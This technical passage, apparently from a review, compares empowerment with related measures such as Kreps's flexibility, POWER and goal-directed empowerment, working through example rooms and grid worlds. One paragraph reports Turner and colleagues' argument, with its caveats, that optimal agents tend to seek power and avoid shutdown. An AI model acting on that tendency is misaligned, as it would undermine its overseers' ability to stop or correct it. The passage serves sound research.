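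With β at zero, the score depends only on the number of actions, as mobility does, so the lottery room again ranks first. A positive β increases that room's lead. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observed this attraction to randomness when they made one of the four rooms noisy, so that each action there moved the agent to a random neighboring cell. The agent spent more time in that room as β increased, but less when a higher γ gave more weight to reaching food reliably.

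They suggest that a negative β would approximate empowerment, because it favors predictable results. It nearly does in the three rooms, but it gives the three-door room 2 bits instead of 1.585 because it counts actions C and D separately.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also object that the empowerment of a whole path isn't the sum of the empowerment of its steps, so an agent can't build it up step by step as it can path entropy. That is true of mutual information along a path, but the long-run rule instead adds up the scores of separate states, and an agent can use any score for a state as a reward.

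A defender of empowerment can reply that it was meant to value states, not to produce activity. Before the path-entropy paper, Anthony and colleagues had stressed that empowerment depends on the state and not on how the agent travels through the world, and that it is not a method of exploration. Jung and colleagues compare an empowered agent to a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick, who sensibly stands still in the middle of the goal because he doesn't know which way he will have to dive.

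This reply works for empowerment as a measure, but less well for the agents in these experiments, which had only empowerment to guide them. A goalkeeper waits for a kick and then dives, but the pendulum agent has nothing comparable to wait for, so it would keep balancing the pole for as long as the simulation ran.

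## Whether empowered states prepare an agent for goals it does not yet have

The comparison with a goalkeeper assumes that a state with many options is a good place for an agent to wait until it has a goal. Salge and colleagues propose a version of this assumption, the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that maximizing empowerment produces behavior that helps with a range of goals, even though it requires no task. They name one clear exception, which is that an agent that maximizes empowerment won't go to a state with low empowerment, even if somebody wants it to. They also leave open when maximizing empowerment helps with a task that somebody specifies only later.

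The hypothesis can mean that empowered behavior is itself useful, as when the pendulum agent swings the pole upright. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) relies on this meaning. It trains a policy with each state's empowerment as the reward, then applies that policy unchanged to a task with its own reward. The choice of horizon matters here too, because nearly all states in the paper's grid world had the same empowerment over 32 steps.

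The hypothesis can also mean that an agent should wait in an empowered state and change its behavior once it learns its goal. The exception is then less of a problem, because the agent can move to a state with low empowerment when asked to. Under this interpretation, the hypothesis depends on whether empowered states are better starting points on average. Answering that requires specifying which goals might come up and how likely each one is.

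### Flexibility as uncertainty about future tastes

Economists worked on this question long before anyone defined empowerment. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a set of options now and one option from that set later. He assumed that they never consider a set worse than any of its subsets. They may also prefer two sets combined to either set alone, which someone who already knew which option she would pick would have no reason to do.

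Suppose a commuter thinks she is equally likely to feel energetic or tired tomorrow. She values the bus at 6 either way, and the bicycle at 10 if she is energetic but 2 if she is tired. Either one alone is worth 6 on average. Having both is worth 8 on average, because she can cycle when she is energetic and take the bus when she is tired.

Kreps's theorem says when a person's ranking of sets fits this pattern. The ranking must be consistent and must never place a set below one of its subsets. It also has to meet a third condition: if adding some options to a set makes no difference, adding them must still make no difference after the set has grown in other ways. A ranking of finite sets meets these conditions exactly when it matches the formula

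value of a set = Σ p(k) × (value of the best option in the set for taste k), adding up over the possible tastes k

The person then behaves as if she might turn out to have any of several tastes, each with a probability p(k). Walking to work, which she values at 5 if energetic and 1 if tired, adds no value to a choice between bicycle and bus because it is never the best option. Under Pattanaik and Xu's conditions, it would have to increase her freedom.

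Counting options is a special case of this formula, in which the agent has one possible taste for each option, all equally likely, and with each taste it would value only the matching option. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach, so ranking sets of outcomes by empowerment gives the same order as an agent with those possible tastes would.

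That agent may want more than one outcome. Suppose it will later learn a reward for each outcome, and nothing distinguishes the outcomes in advance. Suppose also that the agent will act only once and that the result of every action is certain. This is the most favorable case for the hypothesis. The best of four rewards is at least as high, on average, as the best of three, whichever outcomes they are, so empowerment never ranks a worse starting state above a better one.

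In Kreps's model, a person always gets the option she picks. Nehring (1999) extended the analysis to cases where chance determines which set of options a person gets. The lottery room is an extreme case, because each set the agent can get by chance contains only one outcome. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) used lotteries over outcomes as the options. Every action in the three rooms is such a lottery, so each room is a set of lotteries.

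In Kreps's version, doubling a taste's probability and halving its values changes no choice, and quite different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking. Dekel and his co-authors show that the list is essentially unique when the options include lotteries. Their model also allows a person to prefer fewer options, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts. Kreps's formula and empowerment don't allow this, because an extra option can never lower either value.

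### Average value over many rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, apply the idea of uncertain tastes to Markov decision processes. In place of a taste they use a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. The optimal value V*(s) is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible for that reward function. They define

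POWER of s = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)], averaging over the reward functions R

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for some small cases in which each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With K such states to choose from, its POWER would be K/(K + 1).

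In another case, the agent can visit the second state but must return on the next step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can collect a better reward in the second state only every other step. Empowerment is 1 bit at any horizon, whether or not the agent can stay in the second state. Empowerment depends only on where the agent can be at the end of the horizon, whereas POWER includes the rewards along the way.

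Turner and colleagues give two more cases of this kind. In one, empowerment alternates between even and odd horizons, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. In the other, two states have equal empowerment although one lets the agent choose an early reward and a late reward independently. They concede that measuring influence over the whole path might fix empowerment, but consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes because it is defined in terms of optimal value.

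POWER depends on which rewards the agent expects. If only a dead end ever carries a reward, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons between states that hold for most reward distributions, and they find that symmetry in the environment can guarantee such comparisons.

An option is a record of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state under a given policy. An option is useful if it is the single best one for some reward function. If swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every useful option at state B into an option at state A, then A "contains a copy" of B's options and has at least as much POWER as B for most reward distributions.

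"Most" here means that if the rewards in any distribution are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favor A as favor B. The proof uses the swap, which turns each version that favors B into a different version that favors A.

A room with three reliable doors contains a copy of any room with two reliable doors. But the theorem can't be used to compare any two of the original three rooms, because relabeling can't turn a 70% or one-in-eight chance into a certainty. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet.

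Turner and colleagues were mainly interested in the claim that highly intelligent AI systems would tend to seek power whatever their goals. They use a similar symmetry argument to show that, for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any given dead end. In Pac-Man the dead end is "game over", and for an AI system it could be shutdown. However, this result weights all reassignments of the rewards equally, and designers don't pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues also caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

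A state with high POWER is also not necessarily useful to an agent that already has its goal. In one example, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, which gives access to three final states, and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, which gives access to only two of those three. Yet the first move is optimal for only a third of the rewards, because an agent that wants one of the two shared final states should take the other route. An agent that doesn't have its goal yet has a reason to go where POWER is high, but it may lose that reason once it has the goal.

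Like empowerment, POWER assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. Someone who buys a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, but it would be strange to say that she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore modify the measure to use the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible policy. Their example has five final states, two of which each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that chooses at random has a POWER of 0.5, one that knows how to reach all but those two states has 0.75, and one that knows everything has 0.83.

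### What the rooms are worth

A one-step calculation is enough for the three rooms. Suppose each of the eight outcomes has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent chooses a room, learns the rewards, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The average of this highest expected reward, taken over the possible rewards, equals the room's POWER if the agent stays forever in whatever outcome it reaches.

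In the three-door room the agent gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. In the lottery room it gets a random outcome, which averages 1/2. In the unreliable room, each action has at least a 10% chance of producing each of the four outcomes, plus an extra 60% for the intended one. The average is therefore

0.1 × (4 × 0.5) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68

where 0.8 is the average of the best of four draws. The table adds a fourth room with two reliable doors to different outcomes.

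| | Lottery room | Unreliable room | Three-door room | Two-door room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 0.643 | 1.585 | 1 |
| Average reward of the best action | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.667 |

Ranking the original three rooms by average reward gives the same order as ranking them by empowerment. But the two-door room has more empowerment than the unreliable room and a slightly lower average reward.

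The two measures disagree because they treat mistakes differently. Suppose the two doors worked only nine times in ten, like the noisy line between the sender and receiver. Empowerment would drop by 47%, from 1 bit to 0.53. The average reward would drop from 0.667 to 0.633. An agent without any influence gets 0.5, so the advantage over that agent would shrink by only 20%. Empowerment drops more because mistakes make a message hard to decode, while an agent that ends up behind the wrong door still receives whatever reward is there.

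Empowerment and average reward also treat extra options differently. Going from 16 reliable doors to 32 adds a full bit of empowerment, as much as going from one to two, but raises the average reward only from 0.94 to 0.97. When the agent has to gamble, empowerment can therefore favor the worse choice even if every door works perfectly. Suppose one corridor leads to a two-door room half the time and a 32-door room the other half, while a second corridor always leads to a seven-door room. The greedy rule from the previous section picks the first corridor, because it gives 3 bits on average and the second gives 2.81. But an agent preparing for an unknown goal should take the second, because its average reward is 0.875 and the first corridor's is 0.82.

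### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues start from empowerment and ask what it implies about uncertain rewards, which are the starting point for POWER. In their version of empowerment, each skill runs until a random stopping time, so it gives a probability distribution over the states where the agent might stop.

Consider all the distributions the agent could produce from a given starting state. Ji and colleagues show that potential empowerment is the radius of this set:

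empowerment of s = min over q of [max over reachable p of D(p‖q)], where D(p‖q) = Σ p(o) log₂ [p(o)/q(o)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm also computes for each action sequence. It measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q, but it isn't a true distance because swapping p and q can change it. The formula chooses the central distribution q to minimize the divergence of the farthest reachable distribution from q, and this minimum is the radius. At the optimum, every skill in use produces a distribution whose divergence from q equals the radius.

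In the three-door room, the central distribution gives each door's outcome a probability of 1/3, and each door's distribution is 1.585 bits from it. In the unreliable room, the central distribution gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, and each action's distribution is 0.643 bits from it. In the lottery room, all actions give the same distribution, so the set is a single point with a radius of zero.

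Information theorists already knew that a channel's capacity is a radius of this kind. Ji and colleagues extend an earlier result about skills to describe what an empowered agent looks for, which is a state at the center of a wide range of possible futures. This improves on closeness centrality because it also applies to randomness and continuous states. The theorem establishes only that an empowered state has a large set of reachable distributions. Ji and colleagues use examples to show that such states also look central on a map.

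The most informative example is a five-by-five grid with walls, a hallway and a key. The agent can move, stay, or pick up and drop the key at the top of the hallway, and it can't enter certain cells without the key. Ji and colleagues trained an agent to follow the long-run rule. Starting from the bottom of the hallway, the agent walked up to the key, picked it up, and only then went to the middle of the grid. In an open grid without a key, it went to the middle. The agent took the key without having a goal that required it, as a person might keep a corkscrew with no bottle to open, and nobody had to tell it that keys are useful.

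### Hitting times and doorways

Ji and colleagues also express empowerment in terms of time. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts from the same starting state, each time running one skill until it stops. Consider the average number of attempts it needs to stop in a particular state, first when it draws a skill at random each time and then when it uses the same skill every time. Empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second, for the best set of skills.

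In the three-door room, an agent that picks doors at random needs three attempts on average to get outcome 6, and an agent committed to action B needs one. The logarithm of 3/1 is 1.585 bits. In the unreliable room, random choice takes four attempts to produce outcome 1 and commitment to action A takes 1.43, a ratio of 2.8. Commitment to A makes the other outcomes slower, since each takes ten attempts instead of four, a ratio of 0.4. Action A leads to outcome 1 seven times in ten, so the average is

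0.7 × log₂ 2.8 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.643 bits

This may explain why doorways score high. From a doorway, committing to "go left" instead of "go right" greatly changes how soon the agent ends up in the left room. Deep inside the left room, most skills end in that room, and the right room takes a long time to reach whichever skill the agent chooses.

To test this, Ji and colleagues calculated potential empowerment on eight-by-eight grids divided by walls. With γ at 0.95, where a skill runs for many steps, the highest values were around the opening in the wall, whether it was in the middle or near a corner. With γ at 0.5, skills were short, and the centers of the two sides could also have high values. The two small rooms in the previous section showed the same shift from centers to doorway as the horizon grew.

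Ji and colleagues present the hitting-time formula under the title "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states", but the formula proves less than that. It holds for every state, bottleneck or not, and it counts whole attempts instead of steps. The evidence about doorways comes from the grids. The calculations used only a sample of the possible skills, so the values on the maps are lower bounds.

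### A guaranteed benefit

The main result for the hypothesis is a lower bound on how much an agent gains from its skills when it later learns a reward. Ji and colleagues draw a separate reward for each state from a bell curve centered on zero, with a variance equal to the number of states. Nothing in this prior favors one state over another. The agent learns the rewards and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Averaged over the possible rewards,

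return of the best skill ≥ I / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the skill and the state where the agent stops. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the guarantee is about 0.34 per bit. An agent with no influence gets zero on average, so the whole return comes from being able to choose.

The reward variance grows with the number of states so that the result doesn't depend on how finely the map is divided. If each cell is split in two, the agent spreads its time over twice as many independent rewards, which partly cancel out. Doubling the variance makes up for this.

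The proof has two steps. First, suppose the agent could choose only between one skill and a random mix of all its skills. By taking whichever is better for the reward it learns, it would gain half the average difference in reward between them. That difference is large if the skill's distribution over states is far from the mix. Second, mutual information can be large only if the skills' distributions are, on the whole, far from the mix. High mutual information therefore guarantees differences between skills, which are useful when any state could turn out to be the rewarding one.

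The rooms show how cautious the guarantee is. With eight outcomes, each reward has a variance of 8:

| | Lottery room | Unreliable room | Three-door room | Two-door room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 0.643 | 1.585 | 1 |
| Guaranteed average return | 0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Actual average return | 0 | 1.75 | 2.39 | 1.60 |

The actual return is four to eight times the guaranteed one. In small tests, Ji and colleagues found that the bound tightens as actions become more reliable and loosens as the number of targets grows.

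They call this a partial answer to Salge and colleagues' hypothesis. In a world with finitely many states and an even-handed prior, an agent with high empowerment can't be badly prepared. But they found three ways in which empowerment can mislead an agent preparing for unknown rewards.

### A bound is not a ranking

A guaranteed minimum return for each state doesn't determine which state is better. For example, the unreliable room has a lower guaranteed return than the two-door room but a higher actual return.

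Ji and colleagues make the point with a different pair of states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. From the second, it can aim at any of three targets, and it reaches the one it chose 77% of the time and one of the other two the rest of the time. The first state has higher empowerment (1 bit versus 0.57) but a lower average return (0.80 versus 0.95).

This example is flawed because the variance of each reward equals the number of targets. The variance is 2 for the two certain targets and 3 for the three unreliable ones, so the unreliable targets also have larger rewards at stake. If both states belonged to one world and all rewards had a variance of 1, the two certain targets would have the higher return, 0.564 compared with 0.550, as empowerment predicts.

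The conclusion still holds after the correction. If the agent hits its target 80% of the time instead of 77%, the unreliable room's three targets are worth 0.592, more than the two certain ones in the two-door room, although their empowerment is still only 0.66 bits. The unreliable room is worth more whether both rooms' rewards follow a uniform distribution or a bell curve.

### Many outcomes that hardly differ

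In a continuous space, empowerment can grow without limit while its benefit for later goals approaches zero. Ji and colleagues construct a world with K skills, each of which takes the agent straight to its own target, where it stays. The targets are distinct but all lie within a distance ε of one point. Unless the agent stops before moving, the skill it used can be identified from the state where it stops, so empowerment is γ log₂ K bits, however small ε is.

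If the reward changes by at most 1 per meter and all targets lie within ε meters of the center, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With γ at 0.9 and 1,024 targets within a millimeter of the center, the agent has 9 bits of empowerment, but choosing the best skill instead of the worst increases its return by at most 0.0018. Adding targets in the same space raises empowerment without changing that limit.

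This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which assumed that each state's reward is independent of its neighbors' rewards. Under that assumption, two neighboring cells can differ in value as much as two distant ones. Few real goals have rewards that vary so much between neighboring states. For example, a person who asks a robot for a glass of water doesn't care if the glass is a tenth of a millimeter out of place.

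Sensor noise limits the problem, but the result then depends on the noise level, as with the sled. A suitable level depends on how small a difference could matter to a future goal, which empowerment doesn't measure.

### Rewards that fall mainly on some states

The even-handed prior also assumes that every state is equally likely to be important. Ji and colleagues replace it with a prior under which rewards vary more in some directions than in others. A direction is a pattern of reward across the states, such as "high in the kitchen and low in the attic". The guarantee shrinks with the square root of the variance in the direction where rewards vary least. If rewards never vary in some direction, the guarantee is zero.

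The actual benefit can be zero too. Ji and colleagues again give the agent K skills that lead to K separate targets, but now every target has the same reward, whatever that reward turns out to be. They keep the total variance of the rewards fixed so that the result doesn't come from making the rewards small. The agent has γ log₂ K bits of empowerment but gains nothing from being able to choose its target.

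The three rooms show a milder version of this. Suppose only outcomes 1 to 4 ever carry a reward, still uniform between 0 and 1. The unreliable room is still worth 0.68. The lottery room is worth 0.25, because half of its outcomes carry no reward. The three-door room is worth nothing, because it leads only to outcomes 5, 6 and 7. Its empowerment is still 1.585 bits, so an agent that maximized empowerment would still choose it.

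This agent needs to know which outcomes are likely to matter, and a better estimate of the channel, a different horizon or a finer sensor would not help. Ordinary agents usually have at least some idea of what will matter. A household robot's next order is uncertain, but it is far more likely to involve the dishes than the precise angle of the curtains. Kreps's formula can represent such knowledge in the probabilities and values of the tastes, and POWER can represent it in its distribution of rewards. The formula for empowerment has no term for it, so a designer who wants to use this knowledge has to add weights.

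## Weighting action sequences by reward

The simplest weights come from a reward that the agent already knows. A robot on its way to fetch a cup has a reason to keep some options open, because its owner may change the order before it gets there. To account for this, a designer can either compute empowerment only over choices of action that earn enough reward, or add reward and empowerment together. Either way, the designer has to decide how much reward to give up for more empowerment.

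### Empowerment with a minimum reward

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, leave the channel as it is and restrict how the agent may use it. They start from the action value Q(s, aⁿ), which is the total reward that the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence aⁿ from state s and acts optimally from then on. Goal-directed empowerment is

max I(Aⁿ; O), over all choices of p(aⁿ) for which the average of Q(s, aⁿ) is at least Q̄

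The threshold Q̄ is the lowest expected reward the designer will accept from that state. It applies to the average, so the agent can still use a low-value sequence if it uses better ones often enough.

Suppose outcome 1 in the unreliable room has a reward of 1 and the other outcomes have none. Action A then has an expected reward of 0.7, and the other three actions have 0.1 each. If the agent takes all four equally often, it gets 0.25 on average, so a threshold of 0.25 or less changes nothing.

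With a threshold of 0.4, the agent must take action A half the time, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. It keeps the outcomes as varied as possible by dividing the other half equally among B, C and D. Outcome 1 then has probability 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, which gives a variety of 1.922 bits. The uncertainty given the action is still 1.357 bits, so 0.565 of the original 0.643 bits of empowerment remain. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent must always take action A, which leaves no empowerment. No choice of actions satisfies a higher threshold.

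The same threshold of 0.4 rules out the other two rooms. The lottery room offers an expected reward of 0.125 whatever the agent does, and the three-door room, which has the highest plain empowerment, offers zero.

### The changed algorithm

To find the best probabilities in general, Catenacci Volpi and Polani use a Lagrangian, a standard way of turning a condition into part of the quantity to maximize:

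I(Aⁿ; O) + μ × (average of Q(s, aⁿ) − Q̄)

A further term, left out here, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier μ is the rate at which the agent loses bits as the reward threshold rises. In the unreliable room with a threshold of 0.4, μ is 1, so raising the threshold by 0.01 would lose the agent about 0.01 bits. If the probabilities that maximize plain empowerment already meet the threshold, μ is zero.

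The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs only one change. In each round, it multiplies each sequence's probability by 2 to the power D(a) + μQ(s, a) instead of D(a) alone. Sequences therefore gain probability if their outcomes are distinctive or they lead to more reward. In the unreliable room with μ at 1, the probability of action A rises from 0.25 to 0.336 after one update and 0.396 after two, and settles at 0.5.

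A designer can also choose μ and let the threshold follow from it:

| μ | Probability of action A | Expected reward | Empowerment left, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.643 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.565 |
| 1.87 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.349 |
| 2.81 or more | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |

With μ at zero, the result is plain empowerment, and with a large μ the agent considers only the sequences with the highest reward. Each row adds 0.15 to the expected reward, but the first of these steps loses 0.078 bits and the last loses 0.349.

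When each action has only one possible result, the maximum of I + μ × average Q is the base-2 logarithm of a weighted count of outcomes, in which an outcome of value Q counts as 2 to the power μQ. Suppose outcome 7 of the three-door room is again the fall down the stairs, now with a reward of −1. If μ is 1, the fall counts as half an outcome, so the maximum is log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 instead of log₂ 3 = 1.585. Bricking up the third door would still lower the maximum, to 1, because every outcome has a positive weight, however low its value.

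### What a goal costs in a grid world

Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested the method in grid worlds where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. A move usually has an 80% chance of succeeding and otherwise takes the agent sideways. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent maximizes reward by arriving as soon as possible.

In a nine-by-nine grid with a two-step horizon and μ at zero, the agent averaged 1.93 bits of empowerment, or about 3.8 effective options, and its average action value was −8.4. The average action value rose to −8.08 with μ at 0.25 and to −6.63 with μ at 128. With μ at 128, the agent behaved exactly like one that maximizes reward, and its goal-directed empowerment was close to zero in nearly every state. Four states kept about 0.4 bits because several sequences from them were almost equally good.

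They also measure regret, the best achievable reward minus the average action value. It was 1.78 steps with μ at zero and fell toward zero as μ increased. Even the regret at zero is small because it covers only two steps of probing actions, after which the action value assumes that the agent takes an optimal path to the goal. An agent that kept maximizing empowerment could settle in the best-connected part of the grid and never reach the goal.

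In a 23-by-23 maze with μ set to 1, the goal reduced empowerment most along a line of states in each room that pointed straight toward it. On that line only one direction is best, whereas an agent off to the side can often choose between two perpendicular moves that bring it equally close. Scores along the line fell further near the goal because an agent that is almost there has few good ways to reach it.

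### A separate policy for reaching the goal

An agent that simply moves to states with more goal-directed empowerment may end up farther from its goal, because the score measures how much information the permitted actions can carry. Reward only affects which actions the agent may use and how often.

The hallway outside the three rooms is an extreme case if only outcome 1 is rewarded. Catenacci Volpi and Polani use one value of μ for all states because they found no obvious way to set comparable thresholds for each state. In the three-door room no action earns a reward, so μ doesn't favor any of them, and the room keeps its 1.585 bits however large μ is. An agent that follows the score alone always enters that room and never gets the reward.

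They repair this with a separate policy, which also counts the value of the actions:

score of action a in state s = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [R + goal-directed empowerment of s′ + μ × average of Q(s′, aⁿ)]

Here R is the immediate reward, and the average uses the action probabilities that the algorithm found for s′. With μ at 1, the unreliable room now scores 0.565 + 0.4 = 0.965, still less than the three-door room's 1.585. Once μ exceeds about 2.23, the unreliable room scores higher and the agent goes there.

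The Q in this formula describes an agent that acts optimally after the probing actions, not one that follows the new policy. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried to make Q and the policy consistent by recalculating each from the other, but the results oscillated, so they calculate the policy only once.

### Stopping at the tunnel

This shortcut has a visible effect in a 12-by-12 grid with a four-step horizon. The shortest route to the goal runs through a narrow tunnel, and every other route is much longer. Empowerment is low inside the tunnel because the agent can only go forward or back.

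| μ | Average action value | Behavior at the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −14.61 | Stops at the entrance |
| 0.04 | −14.49 | Stops one step inside |
| 0.17 | −13.88 | Goes through and reaches the goal |

The agent stops because moving one step closer to the goal improves the action value by about 1, which counts for only 0.03 bits in the formula when μ is 0.03. The agent won't take any step that reduces its empowerment by more than that. Q treats staying put as a delay of just one step, because it is calculated as if the agent will soon set off for the goal. But the agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it stays again, and the delay grows without limit.

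Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stop as caution. The agent doesn't fully commit to its current goal and waits where it could also serve a new one. That would be sensible if a new goal were likely, but the calculation includes μ and no probability of a new goal, so an agent whose goal was certain to stay the same would stop at the same place.

One experiment tested whether caution helps when the goal moves during a run. In an 18-by-18 grid, with a three-step horizon and μ at 0.03, the empowered agent took a longer route around a tunnel, while a reward-maximizing agent went through it. After five, six, seven or eight steps, the goal jumped to a random place, and each agent headed there using its own method. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the empowered agent did no worse than the other agent after the jump, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for keeping options open, because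 the goal moved in every run. If it had stayed in place, the detour would only have delayed the agent.

In another grid the agent could choose between two goals. The way to the first led through penalty cells, where each step carried a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1. The way to the second led through noisy cells, where the agent slipped 20% of the time, compared with 1% elsewhere. With μ at 10.2 the agent crossed the noisy cells, as a reward-maximizing agent would. With μ at 6.7 it crossed the penalty cells to avoid losing control. In both cases it first walked up the middle of the grid, putting off the choice between the goals for as long as it could.

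### Adding reward and empowerment over time

Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, add the two quantities at every step instead of planning from a fixed value of Q. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Their version adds a term for information:

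V(s) = max over π of [α × average reward + β × I(A; S′) + γ × average V(s′)]

The policy π gives the probability of each action A in state s, and S′ is the next state. The weights α and β balance reward against the agent's one-step influence. If β is zero, the agent maximizes reward as usual, and if α is zero, it maximizes its total one-step influence. Only the ratio of α to β affects behavior, since doubling both doubles every value.

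Leibfried and colleagues prove that the recursion has exactly one solution for a fixed pair of weights, and they find it with two nested loops. The inner loop uses a version of Blahut–Arimoto to find the best action probabilities in each state, and the outer loop updates the values. Each pass of the outer loop shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ, so the method avoids the oscillation that Catenacci Volpi and Polani ran into.

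The information term covers the actions the agent takes, so it measures effective empowerment. For a single decision in the unreliable room with α and β both at 1, the calculation is the same as the earlier one with μ at 1. But this agent actually takes action B, C or D half the time, and earns 0.4 on average instead of the 0.7 it could earn. It gives up reward to make its behavior informative, although it would have the same options in the room if it always took action A.

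A second version avoids this drawback. The agent first learns a policy for empowerment alone. The information that this policy would generate in each state is then added to the reward as a bonus. The agent receives the bonus for visiting a state, whichever action it takes there.

Leibfried and colleagues illustrate the recursion on a 16-by-16 grid, where a move works as intended only 20% of the time. With α at zero, the highest values were in the middles of the two rooms and at the door between them. The goal had a low value because reaching it ends the episode, after which the agent can't influence anything. As they shifted the weight from empowerment to reward, states closer to the goal came to have higher values.

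Leibfried and colleagues then tested both versions with neural networks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, against DDPG, PPO and SAC, all standard methods at the time. SAC already rewards an agent for unpredictable actions. They show that their information term reduces to this bonus if a uniform guess replaces the best guess of the action from its result.

Both versions sped up early learning in the three pendulum tasks. The first also did so for the four-legged Ant robot, and the second improved SAC's results for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, the first version beat DDPG and PPO in every task except the hopper, but it wasn't consistently better than SAC. Adding the bonus to SAC didn't always help either. The main plots show the best result so far, so they don't show any later decline, but the appendix also gives the ordinary scores.

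Leibfried and colleagues suggest that the mixed results come from tasks that reward states with low empowerment, where seeking reward conflicts with seeking empowerment. Another possible reason is that they chose the weights, 10 for reward and 0.1 for empowerment, in early trials on only two tasks and then used them for every task.

### Empowerment first, reward later

Empowerment and reward can't conflict if the agent pursues them at different times. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* trains an agent to seek empowered states before it has a task, then continues training it with the task's reward alone. Empowerment affects only where the second stage starts, so the designer never has to add empowerment, which is measured in bits, to reward.

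The designer still has to choose a horizon, and the study found that both short and very long ones reduced the benefit. Its solution is discounted empowerment, which adds up the empowerment for every horizon and gives longer ones less weight:

discounted empowerment of s = Σ λᵏ × (k + 1)-step empowerment of s, adding up from k = 0 to the length of the episode

Short horizons can then still distinguish states that score the same over a long horizon. The exact value of λ made little difference, so the study used 0.95 throughout.

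It also compared two meanings of an empowered policy. One policy goes to states with high empowerment. The other uses the action probabilities that achieve the channel's capacity in each state, without looking for a better state. Both learned later goals faster than an untrained agent, and the one that went to empowered states learned fastest.

The benefit of pre-training depended on the learning algorithm. It was largest for REINFORCE, a simple method whose updates vary a lot from one run to the next, and smaller for an actor-critic method that reduces this variation. PPO showed no clear gain. DQN, which learns the value of each action, learned somewhat faster and ended with better results. The study suggests that pre-training mainly steadies learning, so it helps less when the algorithm already does this.

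That explanation is plausible, but the algorithms also faced different tasks. REINFORCE and actor-critic agents received their position directly and trained separately for every possible goal, for a total of 835 runs per algorithm. PPO and DQN agents learned from images, with a new random goal in each episode. All the tests took place in grid worlds, so they don't show whether pre-training would help a robot.

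Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate empowerment from recordings of earlier behavior and add it to the reward as a bonus while the agent learns to reach goals. They reduce the bonus steadily until it reaches zero halfway through training, which worked better than keeping it constant.

Garg and colleagues also changed the bonus to depend on the highest empowerment reached at any point in the run, before or after the current step, so an agent loses none of it by leaving an empowered state. If the agent earned the bonus for every step it spent in such a state, it might never leave. This matters for one of their tasks, in which a robot arm has to move a block. Estimated empowerment is high when the gripper is next to the block but falls while the arm carries it, because the gripper has to stay closed.

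The bonus improved on the basic learning method in five of nine combinations of task and recorded data, and made little difference in the other four. Each result comes from five training runs. Adding the bonus to two other exploration methods also helped in some tasks.

### Bits and reward have no common unit

Any method that adds empowerment to reward needs an exchange rate between them, and neither quantity determines one. If the reward for outcome 1 in the unreliable room were 100 points instead of 1, μ would have to fall from 1 to 0.01 to leave the agent's behavior unchanged. With the original reward, measuring information in nats instead of bits would require lowering μ from 1 to 0.69. A finer sensor or a longer horizon can add several bits of empowerment without changing the task, and an agent that kept the old μ would then put too much weight on empowerment.

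A μ that suits one world may be useless in another, even when the reward scale is the same. An ordinary step carried a penalty of 1 in both the tunnel grid and the grid with two goals. In the tunnel grid, a μ of 0.17 was enough to make the agent ignore the loss of empowerment, but with μ at 6.7 in the two-goal grid, the agent still accepted a penalty to keep its empowerment.

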